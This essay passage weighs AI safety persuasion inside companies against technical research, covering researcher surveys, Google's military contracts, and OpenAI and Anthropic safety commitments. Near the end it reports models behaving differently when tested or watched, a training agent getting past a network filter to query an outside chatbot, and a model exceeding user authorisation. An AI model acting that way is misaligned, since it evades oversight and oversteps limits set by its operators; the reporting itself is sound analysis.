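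At Google, somebody else would probably have done her ordinary engineering, so her doing it makes little difference. Her persuasion may be harder to replace, because the next engineer might never raise the subject of safety. But it adds less if ten colleagues are already making the same case to the same manager.

Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising safety projects than people to work on them, which suggests that good candidates are hard to replace. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an article recruiting for the same funder, says the shortage is of people who find and check projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Both accounts come from an employer with vacancies to fill, so they may overstate the shortage.

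Small grant programmes have the opposite problem. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform for funding charitable projects, describes a $1 million round with 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Many people may be willing to do safety work even if large funders trust few of them with large projects. An experienced research leader is probably much harder to replace than a new graduate with the same interests.

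### How crowded is each field?

People who compare charitable causes often divide the marginal return into scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good done by solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in work would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in work from adding one person. Multiplying the three gives the good done by one more person.

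Neglectedness can make a large difference to how much one more person achieves. If every doubling of a field's size brings the same progress, one more person achieves 7.5 times as much in a field of 80 as in an equally tractable field of 600. Real fields don't follow this rule exactly. A new field may need several people before it achieves anything, and a problem may be neglected because it is hopeless.

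These figures are close to published ones. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 500 full-time equivalents in non-technical safety work, across 49 organisations, and about 600 in technical research. Another edition lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 full-time equivalents. It labels nine of these as advocacy groups, which have 79 full-time equivalents in total. The rest are mostly research institutes and government bodies, including the European AI Office, which has 50 people.

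The counts come from web searches, organisations' websites and a good deal of guessing. They leave out most people whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations, and commenters found errors in both directions. A member of one academic group estimated that it had 18 technical staff, while the table lists 10. An employee of a Cambridge institute listed at 25 thought perhaps a quarter of its staff worked on AI safety.

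These headcounts also go out of date quickly. The table lists 15 people at FAR.AI, but *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces that the group plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd puts the total in the thousands, but he includes people working on pandemics and other dangers. He compares this with more than 100,000 people working to speed AI up.

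The most serious omission for this comparison is safety promotion itself. Advocacy groups mostly address the public and legislators rather than AI companies or defence departments. Counts of persuaders also leave out people like an engineer at Google who spends an hour a week arguing for more tests.

In the model, the comparison depends heavily on the number of persuaders. Suppose there are 80 persuaders and 600 researchers, with T and A at their original values. Persuasion would then match research even if doubling the number of persuaders raised A by a fifteenth as much as doubling the number of researchers raised T. But if employees who argue for safety at work brought the number of persuaders to the equivalent of 1,200 full-time people, persuasion would have to be just as tractable as research to match it.

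Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn profiles that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. The executive summary, by Rethink Priorities, mentions "quick estimates" that spending on putting safety ideas into practice is less than 10% of spending on research, but gives no calculation. Dickens says he did not seriously try to measure how much work goes into each. His claim that advocacy is much smaller than research fits the headcounts, but the 10% figure is too rough to use in the model.

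Funding is growing too fast for the counts of people to stay current. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million of that in August. The 13 funders in Manifund's table total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some grants appear twice when one funder passes money to another, two funders have no figure for 2025, and many amounts are best guesses.

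Neither source shows how much goes to persuasion. Coefficient Giving's totals combine research with recruitment and training, and Manifund doesn't divide its totals by type of work. Manifund's table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which Dickens considers a significant amount. He says the companies also spend money on policy, mostly to oppose safety regulation. People doing persuasion therefore have opponents as well as few colleagues, and a count of their colleagues doesn't measure that opposition.

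*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, classes about 60% of recorded events in 2024–2026 as technical safety. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. These counts indicate the direction of growth more clearly than the number of people or dollars involved. At least among people who identify with the field, persuasion has probably become relatively more neglected since Muehlhauser's institute moved from strategy to technical research in 2013.

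### What the published rankings rest on

Several people have published lists of priorities for reducing AI risk, but none includes a calculation of the marginal returns of research and persuasion on the same scale.

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, chose eleven priorities by looking for work that people with different views would consider helpful or at least roughly harmless, then selecting what he thought was most neglected relative to its possible benefit. Faster alignment research is first on his list and waking up the world is tenth, but he doesn't give scores or present the list as a ranking. He says outreach and training could multiply all the other work, since one recruiter can supply several researchers or advocates. His method avoids relying entirely on one disputed theory, but it also excludes divisive proposals that might do the most good if their supporters are right.

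Two of Dickens's four top ideas were talking to policymakers about the danger of extinction and drafting legislation for them. The other two concern animal welfare. He ranked talking to AI company executives lower, even though he thought changing half a dozen minds might prevent extinction. He argued that most chief executives already knew about the danger and were building AI anyway, so it was unclear what further information would change their minds. He also preferred governments because they have less incentive to be unsafe and can regulate all companies at once, which matters most if the least careful developer decides the outcome.

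His low ranking of work inside companies is weak evidence. He wrote that helping concerned employees might have enough leverage to overcome his objections, but he relied on intuition because settling the question needed a deeper investigation. He had three months for the whole review and no background in policy. He also set technical research aside at the start because it had more money and other people were better placed to find its gaps. The review can't show that persuasion beats research, because he never compared specific projects of the two kinds.

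Part of his enthusiasm for policy comes from a goal outside the T × A model. He believes that a moratorium on frontier AI would be the best way to prevent extinction, although he says his top ideas don't depend on it. A lasting halt would need no safety method, so it would also rescue the 92 futures in 100 where no developer uses an adequate one. Raising its chance by 0.001 could therefore be worth up to 0.00092 in the basic model, more than twice the value of the same increase in A. But a global halt is probably much harder to achieve than the use of one safety method, so a year of work may raise its chance far less.

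Dickens is more optimistic about policy than about research partly because SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, passed the legislature and failed only when the governor vetoed it. But *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book he cites, found that most factors did not predict whether lobbying would succeed. One of the best predictors was how many former policymakers a campaign employed as lobbyists. An engineer with no government experience may therefore do worse than the average lobbyist.

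Todd and Dickens disagree about what officials lack. Todd thinks the shortage of people in government with technical understanding is especially pressing. Dickens thinks officials mainly lack the will to regulate, and that teaching them about AI in general does net harm because they may conclude that their country must build it first. If Dickens is right, a course on how AI works could lower A even though it looks like safety promotion.

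Another approach is to count the conditions each plan needs to succeed. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a report by Barnett and Scher favours "Off Switch and Halt", a strategy of preparing to stop AI development and then stopping it, which seems to depend on the fewest conditions. Three independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, are all met about 34% of the time, and five such conditions about 17% of the time. But a plan with only one condition is less likely to succeed than either if that condition has a 5% chance, so the count is a poor guide when one step is much harder than the others.

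A survey of experts could have brought in more opinions. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* contacted 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. It asked about goals within governance, so the answers can't rank governance against technical research. It also predates almost all of the public's experience with chatbots.

### Which inputs can anyone measure?

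Data on headcounts and grants are the easiest inputs to improve. Funders could publish separate totals for research, policy and advocacy, and companies could report how many people work on safety. Employers could estimate replaceability by recording how much worse their second-choice candidate looked than the person they hired, though they would still have to guess what that candidate did next.

A is partly measurable. Outsiders can check whether developers ran a test they had promised or delayed a release after a bad result. But companies tend to adopt the least demanding precautions first, so a good record on those may overstate the chance that they would accept a more demanding one. T is harder to estimate, because researchers can test a method only on existing systems, and it has to work on later ones. People can also only forecast when advanced AI will arrive and which company will develop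 it first.

The least certain input is how much one more year of work would change either factor. Suppose A could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and T anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The break-even ratio A/T then ranges from 0.125 to 2.5, a twentyfold difference. The effect of a year's work could vary far more, because most persuaders may change nothing while a few change a very important decision, and the same may be true of researchers. An average over a handful of careers would depend mostly on whether it included one of these exceptions.

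Tracing decisions would give better evidence than tracing careers. An investigator could list the times staff asked a company for a costly precaution, including the requests that failed, and ask managers what they would have done without the request. Managers' answers about hypothetical decisions are unreliable, and companies keep most such requests private. But even a rough success rate would narrow the range of estimates for the return on persuasion more than further argument about the exact value of T.

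## Can AI engineers be persuaded, and by whom?

An employee who argues for safety raises the chance of adoption only if her colleagues believe her, act on that belief, and get the company to decide differently. Belief is the easiest of these to measure, because AI researchers have been answering questionnaires about the dangers of AI since 2016.

### What researchers tell pollsters

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has run four surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The surveys ask how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to now, defining it as research aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than making AI more capable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 35% of respondents to the 2016 survey chose "more" and 12% "much more". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports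 that the two answers together had reached 70% by 2023. A separate survey, described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), had already found 68%.

| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | Want safety prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| 2019 (separate survey) | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Not everyone who replied answered this question. In 2023, for example, 1,329 people did.

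The separate survey defined safety to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which almost any engineer would want, so its 68% may not be comparable with the 47% of 2016. But AI Impacts kept its narrower definition and still got 69% in 2022, so a change of definition can't explain the whole rise. In 2023 it gave some respondents a different wording, which made no significant difference.

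A researcher can answer that society should prioritise safety more without having to say whether her own project should wait for a safety test or whether her employer should give up any revenue.

The low response rates are also a problem. Grace (2024), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the questionnaire. If only 35% of non-respondents wanted more priority for safety, half the share among respondents, the true figure would be about 40%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, and the group pays participants, which should attract some people with no interest in the subject. Most of the groups it compared also replied at similar rates, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents are.

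AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the group invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies (10%). AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

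The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Answers also depend on wording. Respondents gave a median date of 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but the median was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

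According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents researchers at frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it recruits. The sample is therefore probably weakest on the people a persuader most needs to know about.

More recent polls cover something closer to a sacrifice, which is slowing AI development. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped, possibly from the same poll. Even if the 103 researchers were a perfectly random sample, the 40% figure would have a margin of error of more than nine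 percentage points. Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so researchers can want a slower pace without expecting disaster.

### What happens when someone makes the case

Surveys show what researchers believe but not whether an argument changed their minds. The closest thing to a direct test began in 2022, when Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates presented arguments that advanced systems may be hard to align and may resist correction, and answered the researchers' objections.

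*Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) includes a follow-up five to six months after the interviews. Of the 82 people who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. If these answers can be taken at face value, that is a large effect for a single conversation.

These results may overstate the interviews' effect. The study had no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed, and some interviewees might have changed their minds anyway because AI progressed rapidly in 2022. They had all agreed to talk, and some may have wanted to please a friendly interviewer who cared about the answer. A "lasting effect" can be small, and a new action at work could be anything from reading a paper to changing research topic. If the people who didn't reply to the follow-up did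 nothing, the share who acted falls to about 12%.

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns gave 28 researchers who had published at major conferences a selection of introductions to AI risk, and asked how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical texts by people in their own field to philosophical ones. Their favourite was by Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, who as a graduate student in 2013 had told MIRI that its trouble with academics was mostly one of culture and communication. The least popular were long arguments by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

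This fits Steinhardt's diagnosis, but there were only 28 readers, and the texts differed in length, style and conclusion as well as authorship. Gates and Burns also measured whether readers liked the texts, not whether they changed their minds, and a researcher may like an essay because accepting it would require little of her.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI would seek resources and resist being switched off whatever its goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

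Field's result might mean that explaining the ideas would make sceptics more concerned, but it could just as easily mean that people who are already concerned read more about the subject. To distinguish the two, someone would have to teach the ideas to a randomly chosen half of a group of sceptics and compare how concerned the two halves are a year later.

Self-selection is an even bigger problem for talks and debates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered the same questions before and after an event on AI risk. Beforehand, the average audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5%, about three times the average among researchers in the 2023 survey. Speakers at such an event mostly address people who already agree with them, so its effect on the audience is a poor guide to what would happen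 in a meeting of Google engineers.

### Agreeing without changing jobs

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing recklessly to build systems they can't fully control. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, as the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports.

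His choice isn't necessarily inconsistent. Someone who thinks the danger is real and that her own research reduces it has a reason to stay, which gets stronger as the danger grows. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, described in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

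Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews, and it admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. We therefore can't infer how common such views are at the three companies, but the interviews show that people with similar estimates of the risk can draw opposite conclusions about their jobs.

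An engineer who is persuaded that AI is dangerous may resign, move to a safety team, ask for one more test before a release, or carry on as before but feel guiltier. So a persuader who wants the extra test will probably do better to ask for it than to hope the engineer thinks of it.

### Whose word counts?

No AI company pays outside advocates, which is a clear advantage. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. But outsiders often lack technical standing, and the readers in Gates and Burns's study preferred authors from their own field.

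Respected scientists have the standing to persuade AI engineers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do the work of improving AI. An engineer at either company can't easily dismiss such a warning as the view of people who don't understand the technology, or as an attack by her employer's enemies.

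Prestige has limits, however, because an engineer who defers to famous scientists can find one to support either view. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI safety, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Several leading researchers have spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remain unconvinced.

Colleagues can make a more specific case than outsiders because they know the systems and can point to evidence such as last week's test result, which an outsider may never see. It is hard to tell how many people they have persuaded, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a mission of avoiding catastrophe and attracted many employees who shared it, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. Much of the concern inside these companies may therefore come from people who were already concerned when they joined.

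A manager who assigns three engineers to a safety test gets the test done even if all three think it pointless. Convincing a manager is therefore more valuable than convincing an engineer, although Dickens doubted that more information would sway the most senior managers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

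Seniority also determines what a persuader knows. One critic, who advises engineers never to work for a frontier developer, expects these companies to restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff as the stakes rise. A new employee might not learn of an alarming result until after the company has decided on a release. The critic also says that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company will then keep her away from sensitive work. She therefore has to wait for evidence that outsiders will recognise as alarming, and by then it may be too late.

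### Should she join a company to influence it?

80,000 Hours' review of jobs at frontier developers, substantially updated in August 2024, recommends them with the verdict "it's complicated". It thinks some of these jobs, mainly those in alignment research, information security and the design of safety policies, are among the best available for reducing the risk. It advises readers to avoid most of the others, including sales, communications and work on making models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel very good about helping the company succeed.

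It argues for joining partly because of what the employee could do later. She learns how frontier systems are built and meets many of the people who will shape them, which could make her a better persuader or regulator. But some employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, may distrust her for having worked at the company, especially if she still owns shares in it.

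For someone hoping to persuade AI engineers, the most important objection is that they may change her mind instead. An engineer who joins a company because she thinks it is careless will spend her days with people who mostly believe in its decisions, and 80,000 Hours warns that she may come to take the danger less seriously for social reasons. Pay that rises the longer she stays can make it hard to leave. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to quit. It also warns that someone who argues badly can make caution seem unconvincing to her colleagues.

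The critic goes much further, claiming that nobody entering the field now will be able to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a company. Such an employee would have to gain an influential position, avoid adopting the company's outlook, push the company to act against its financial incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. Many of OpenAI's safety-minded staff left, which the critic takes as evidence that financial incentives already outweigh safety concerns there.

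The four conditions are demanding, but they don't show that nobody would succeed. If each had a 50% chance of being met once the previous ones had been, about 6% of entrants would succeed, and a 6% chance of steering a frontier developer would be very valuable. The true chances may be much lower. The critic also demands more than safety promotion requires, since an employee who gets one dangerous model tested properly has done some good even if the industry moves as fast as before.

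A reader replied to the critic that if a company has even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, raising that chance to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. The reader is right that such a small increase would be valuable, but gives no reason to think a typical employee could achieve it. If a typical employee could, and the effects added up, 1,000 of them would raise the chance by ten percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a workforce under commercial pressure.

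Another reader pointed out that a very small harm could cancel so small a gain. Suppose that outside researchers, given enough time, have an 80% chance of solving the problem, and that success by either group is enough. Raising the company's chance by 0.01 points helps only in the 20% of futures where the outsiders fail, so it adds 0.002 points. If the employee's work also speeds up AI and lowers the outsiders' chance by 0.0025 points, that matters only in the 80% of futures where the company fails, so it subtracts 0.002 points and cancels the gain exactly.

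These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that companies would use whatever the outsiders discovered. Another defender of joining doubted this, arguing that a company needs alignment researchers on its staff to turn published work into something it can use. The critic thought ordinary engineers could follow a good enough published method, but conceded that some companies would still cut corners. If the defender is right, the strongest reason to join is to apply safety research, and persuasion is a by-product. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view, counting influence over a company's culture only as a bonus.

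### Recruiting the people who make AI more powerful

If seniority takes years to earn, it may be quicker to persuade someone who already has it. A 2022 proposal was to persuade researchers who make AI more capable to move into safety research, through one-to-one conversations and by making safety work more prestigious. Its proponent drew a comparison with the oil industry, where high pay hasn't made the jobs prestigious. The eventual hope was to move most of the world's AI researchers into safety.

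A critic of this plan replied that more than 10,000 people had attended a single AI conference in 2019, and that talking to every researcher and engineer would take hundreds of thousands of hours or more. The safety field had too few mentors to train that many newcomers. A clumsy campaign could also make researchers more dismissive of the danger.

A supporter answered that fewer than 1,000 people were responsible for most of the progress towards general AI. Spending ten hours on each, including preparation, would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. If 15% then did something new, as in Gates's follow-up, that would be 150 influential people. But the frontier researchers who would refuse the conversation are probably the hardest to persuade, and most of Gates's interviewees did not switch careers.

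The sizes of the two fields also affect the value of persuading an AI developer to move into safety research. If every doubling of a field brings the same progress, adding one person to 600 safety researchers raises their output proportionally about 170 times as much as removing one from 100,000 AI developers lowers theirs. A convert is then worth little more than an equally able recruit from physics. If only 1,000 people matter for progress towards AGI, the ratio falls to less than two, and the convert's leaving AI development is worth almost as much as her joining safety research, unless her employer replaces her.

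### Arguments or visible progress?

Researchers became more concerned between 2016 and 2024, but advocates may not have been the cause. AI also became far more capable in those years, and an engineer who saw it learn to write working software might have started to worry without reading anything about AI risk.

Most of the rise in support for safety research came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the public success of chatbots can't have caused it. Earlier advances in AI could have, and so could the books and papers on AI risk that appeared in those years.

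The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys are more puzzling, because the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety rose by only one percentage point between them. In those fourteen months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, an open letter called for a pause in development, and the chief executives signed the statement on extinction. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047. Neither the advances nor the campaigns seem to have had much effect on the answer about safety. But the question asks about priority relative to the present, so a researcher who had noticed safety work growing might have given the same reply while wanting more of it in absolute terms than before.

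In Field's survey, 78% of the experts agreed that researchers should worry about catastrophe, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so at least 57% agreed without knowing the term. More of them should have known it if advocates had produced most of the concern, because it is one of the advocates' main arguments. They may have absorbed the idea under another name, or taken their cue from Hinton and Bengio. Still, the gap suggests that something other than detailed arguments of the kind MIRI made convinced most of them.

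Better data would be fairly cheap to collect. AI Impacts could survey the same people every year and ask what they had read and which systems they had used since the last survey. An experimenter could randomly assign researchers to read an argument, watch a demonstration of a new model misbehaving, do both, or do neither, and check a year later who had changed projects. Companies could compare staff who get early access to a new model with similar staff who don't, since both groups hear the same public arguments.

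The group that got both would be especially informative, because the two causes may work best together. Engineers may be most receptive just after an accident or a surprising advance, when an argument they once ignored seems to describe something they have seen. If so, a persuader should have her case and a specific request ready before the next incident, and arguments that convince nobody for a year may still help later.

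## Does concern inside an AI company change what the company does?

Even if an engineer convinces her colleagues, chooses a good moment and makes a specific request, the company can say no. Staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly tried to change their companies' decisions. A decision is good evidence that persuasion works only if the company gave something up, kept to the decision long enough to matter, and would have decided differently had nobody inside objected.

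### Google's promises about weapons

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly required Google to create an ethics board to oversee the technology and to promise not to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. The founders could insist on this because they could still refuse to sell. But Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders can't tell whether the board influenced any decision. The founders no longer had the leverage of a pending sale when they later asked for a partly independent legal structure for DeepMind, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly refused.

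Ordinary staff at Google had more success in 2018, when roughly 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, 2026). Google let the contract lapse and published AI Principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

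The Maven protest is the best evidence that organised employees can change a company's conduct, because Google's employees asked for a costly decision and got it. Google may have had other motives too. The protest was bad publicity, and Google said it lacked the government certifications for part of the $10 billion contract, so it might not have won that contract anyway.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its announcement, co-written by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. Google would now apparently accept work if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the harms.

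Hassabis has maintained that the principles have not changed, but the new test is much harder for an employee to use. She can show that a weapons contract breaks a ban on weapons more easily than she can show that its harms outweigh its benefits, especially if she isn't allowed to know what the customer will do with the product.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the letter, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). The employees wanted to keep Google's AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They asked for a refusal rather than better conditions because, they argued, Google would be unable to monitor how the Pentagon used its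 models on classified networks (Semafor, *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal*, 2026).

The Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful purpose, according to reports by Reuters and The Information that Common Dreams, a progressive news site, summarised. The agreement reportedly excludes autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that lack human oversight, but Google gets no veto over lawful military decisions and has to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A former DeepMind employee says the exclusions use the words "should not" and don't bind the Pentagon. If he is right, Google can't enforce the only terms that reflect what the staff wanted.

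Several differences help explain why Google staff lost in 2026 after winning in 2018. The 2018 petition had more than six times as many signatures as the 2026 letter, which arrived on the day Google signed, too late to affect the terms. Refusing had also become riskier, because the Pentagon had just moved to blacklist Anthropic for keeping limits on military use. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* notes that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified work. A refusal would therefore have lost Google business without depriving the Pentagon of AI.

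Google had also moved towards this agreement in small steps. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform that offered Google's Gemini chatbot to all defence personnel, and Google described the classified deal as an amendment to an existing contract, according to IBTimes UK. Managers who had approved the earlier steps may have seen little reason to reject this one.

Some of the staff who objected then left. A Google director resigned in June over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) says that in October the BBC spoke to several workers who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to. The Pentagon had already confirmed on 1 May that Google was one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind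 Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*). Nothing suggests that the resignations changed Google's agreement. They may weaken the next protest, because some of the people most willing to object have gone.

### One employee's attempt to stop it

The DeepMind research scientist published a long account of his campaign after he left. The campaign began in January 2026 as an effort to stop Google from selling cloud services to US immigration agencies, and later aimed to prevent an unrestricted military deal. He guessed that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it could not easily replace a few star researchers. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

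About 250 employees signed a petition he wrote to Dean, most of them within a day or two. In March Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times later reported that this brief, together with the memory of Maven, made some officials wary of relying on Google. The protests may therefore have delayed the deal by making officials nervous about Google's staff.

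The scientist also used his holidays to write 25 pages of proposed contract terms. Under these terms, a review body of seven people, two of them from the cloud business, would examine sensitive contracts. It could delay a contract by at most ten days and would have no veto, but if Pichai overrode its advice, all of Google's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report. Experts in military and surveillance law read the terms and suggested improvements.

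Dean met the scientist for lunch but did not take up a suggestion that he head the review body. The scientist then messaged Hassabis directly, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not reply at first. Their subordinates liked the proposal but expected an answer to take months, even though the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use". Google signed before the scientist received any evaluation.

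His attempts to find help outside Google also failed. At a conference on safe AI in February, the organisers promised to poll their members on a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse and encouraged people to join and vote, but they never held the poll.

This is one person's version, and he says himself that readers can't verify his account of private conversations. Managers may have had good reasons that he never learned. He says senior managers told him throughout March that Google's leadership would never sign such a deal, but it is easy to check that the leadership did sign one. An engineer at DeepMind in Britain also told Bloomberg that managers had responded to staff concerns by encouraging employees to trust the leadership.

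He concludes that a senior position inside the company gives concerned people little influence, because even people in very senior positions could not get a single binding term on an issue this clear. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. His plan depended on Dean telling Pichai that he would leave, and the scientist doubts that Dean ever told him. The campaign's failure therefore shows that it is hard to get a star employee to threaten to leave, but not whether Google would have given in to the threat. Dean had left Google by August, but nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon deal.

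Google's internal checks may also work better on some contracts than on this one. The scientist mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. One reader of the story concluded instead that people should put more effort into laws and less into petitions that nobody has to obey.

None of these disputes was about misalignment. Persuading a company to take misalignment seriously is easier in one respect, because a model that disobeys its operators harms the company as well as the public.

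### OpenAI's promise and its pauses

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team reportedly never got it, and lasted ten months. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said when he resigned that safety had taken second place to products.

Concern inside OpenAI was strong enough to create the team but not to supply it with the promised computing power. The promise should have become easier to keep over time, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 would be a much smaller share of what it had later. But the team needed the chips while they were scarce, and OpenAI couldn't use the same chips to serve ChatGPT's customers or train its next model. OpenAI had set no yearly schedule, and nobody outside the company could check what the team received.

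By 2025 OpenAI had updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

OpenAI acted more cautiously in the summer of 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Rodriguez calls this decision expensive and admirable, and links it to the discovery that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking.

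Astra's release is harder to defend. Safety testers found that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When they told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, Astra wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI began releasing it in early September.

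On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

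OpenAI released Astra after tests could not establish that it was safe, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it misbehaved in tests. Two decisions are too few to establish a policy, but they suggest that OpenAI holds back a model when it has evidence of danger, not when it merely lacks evidence of safety. If so, a researcher who can turn a vague worry into a clear test failure may do more to stop a release than one who argues for caution in general. It is unclear who inside OpenAI argued for either decision.

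### Anthropic gives up a promise

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, originally committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

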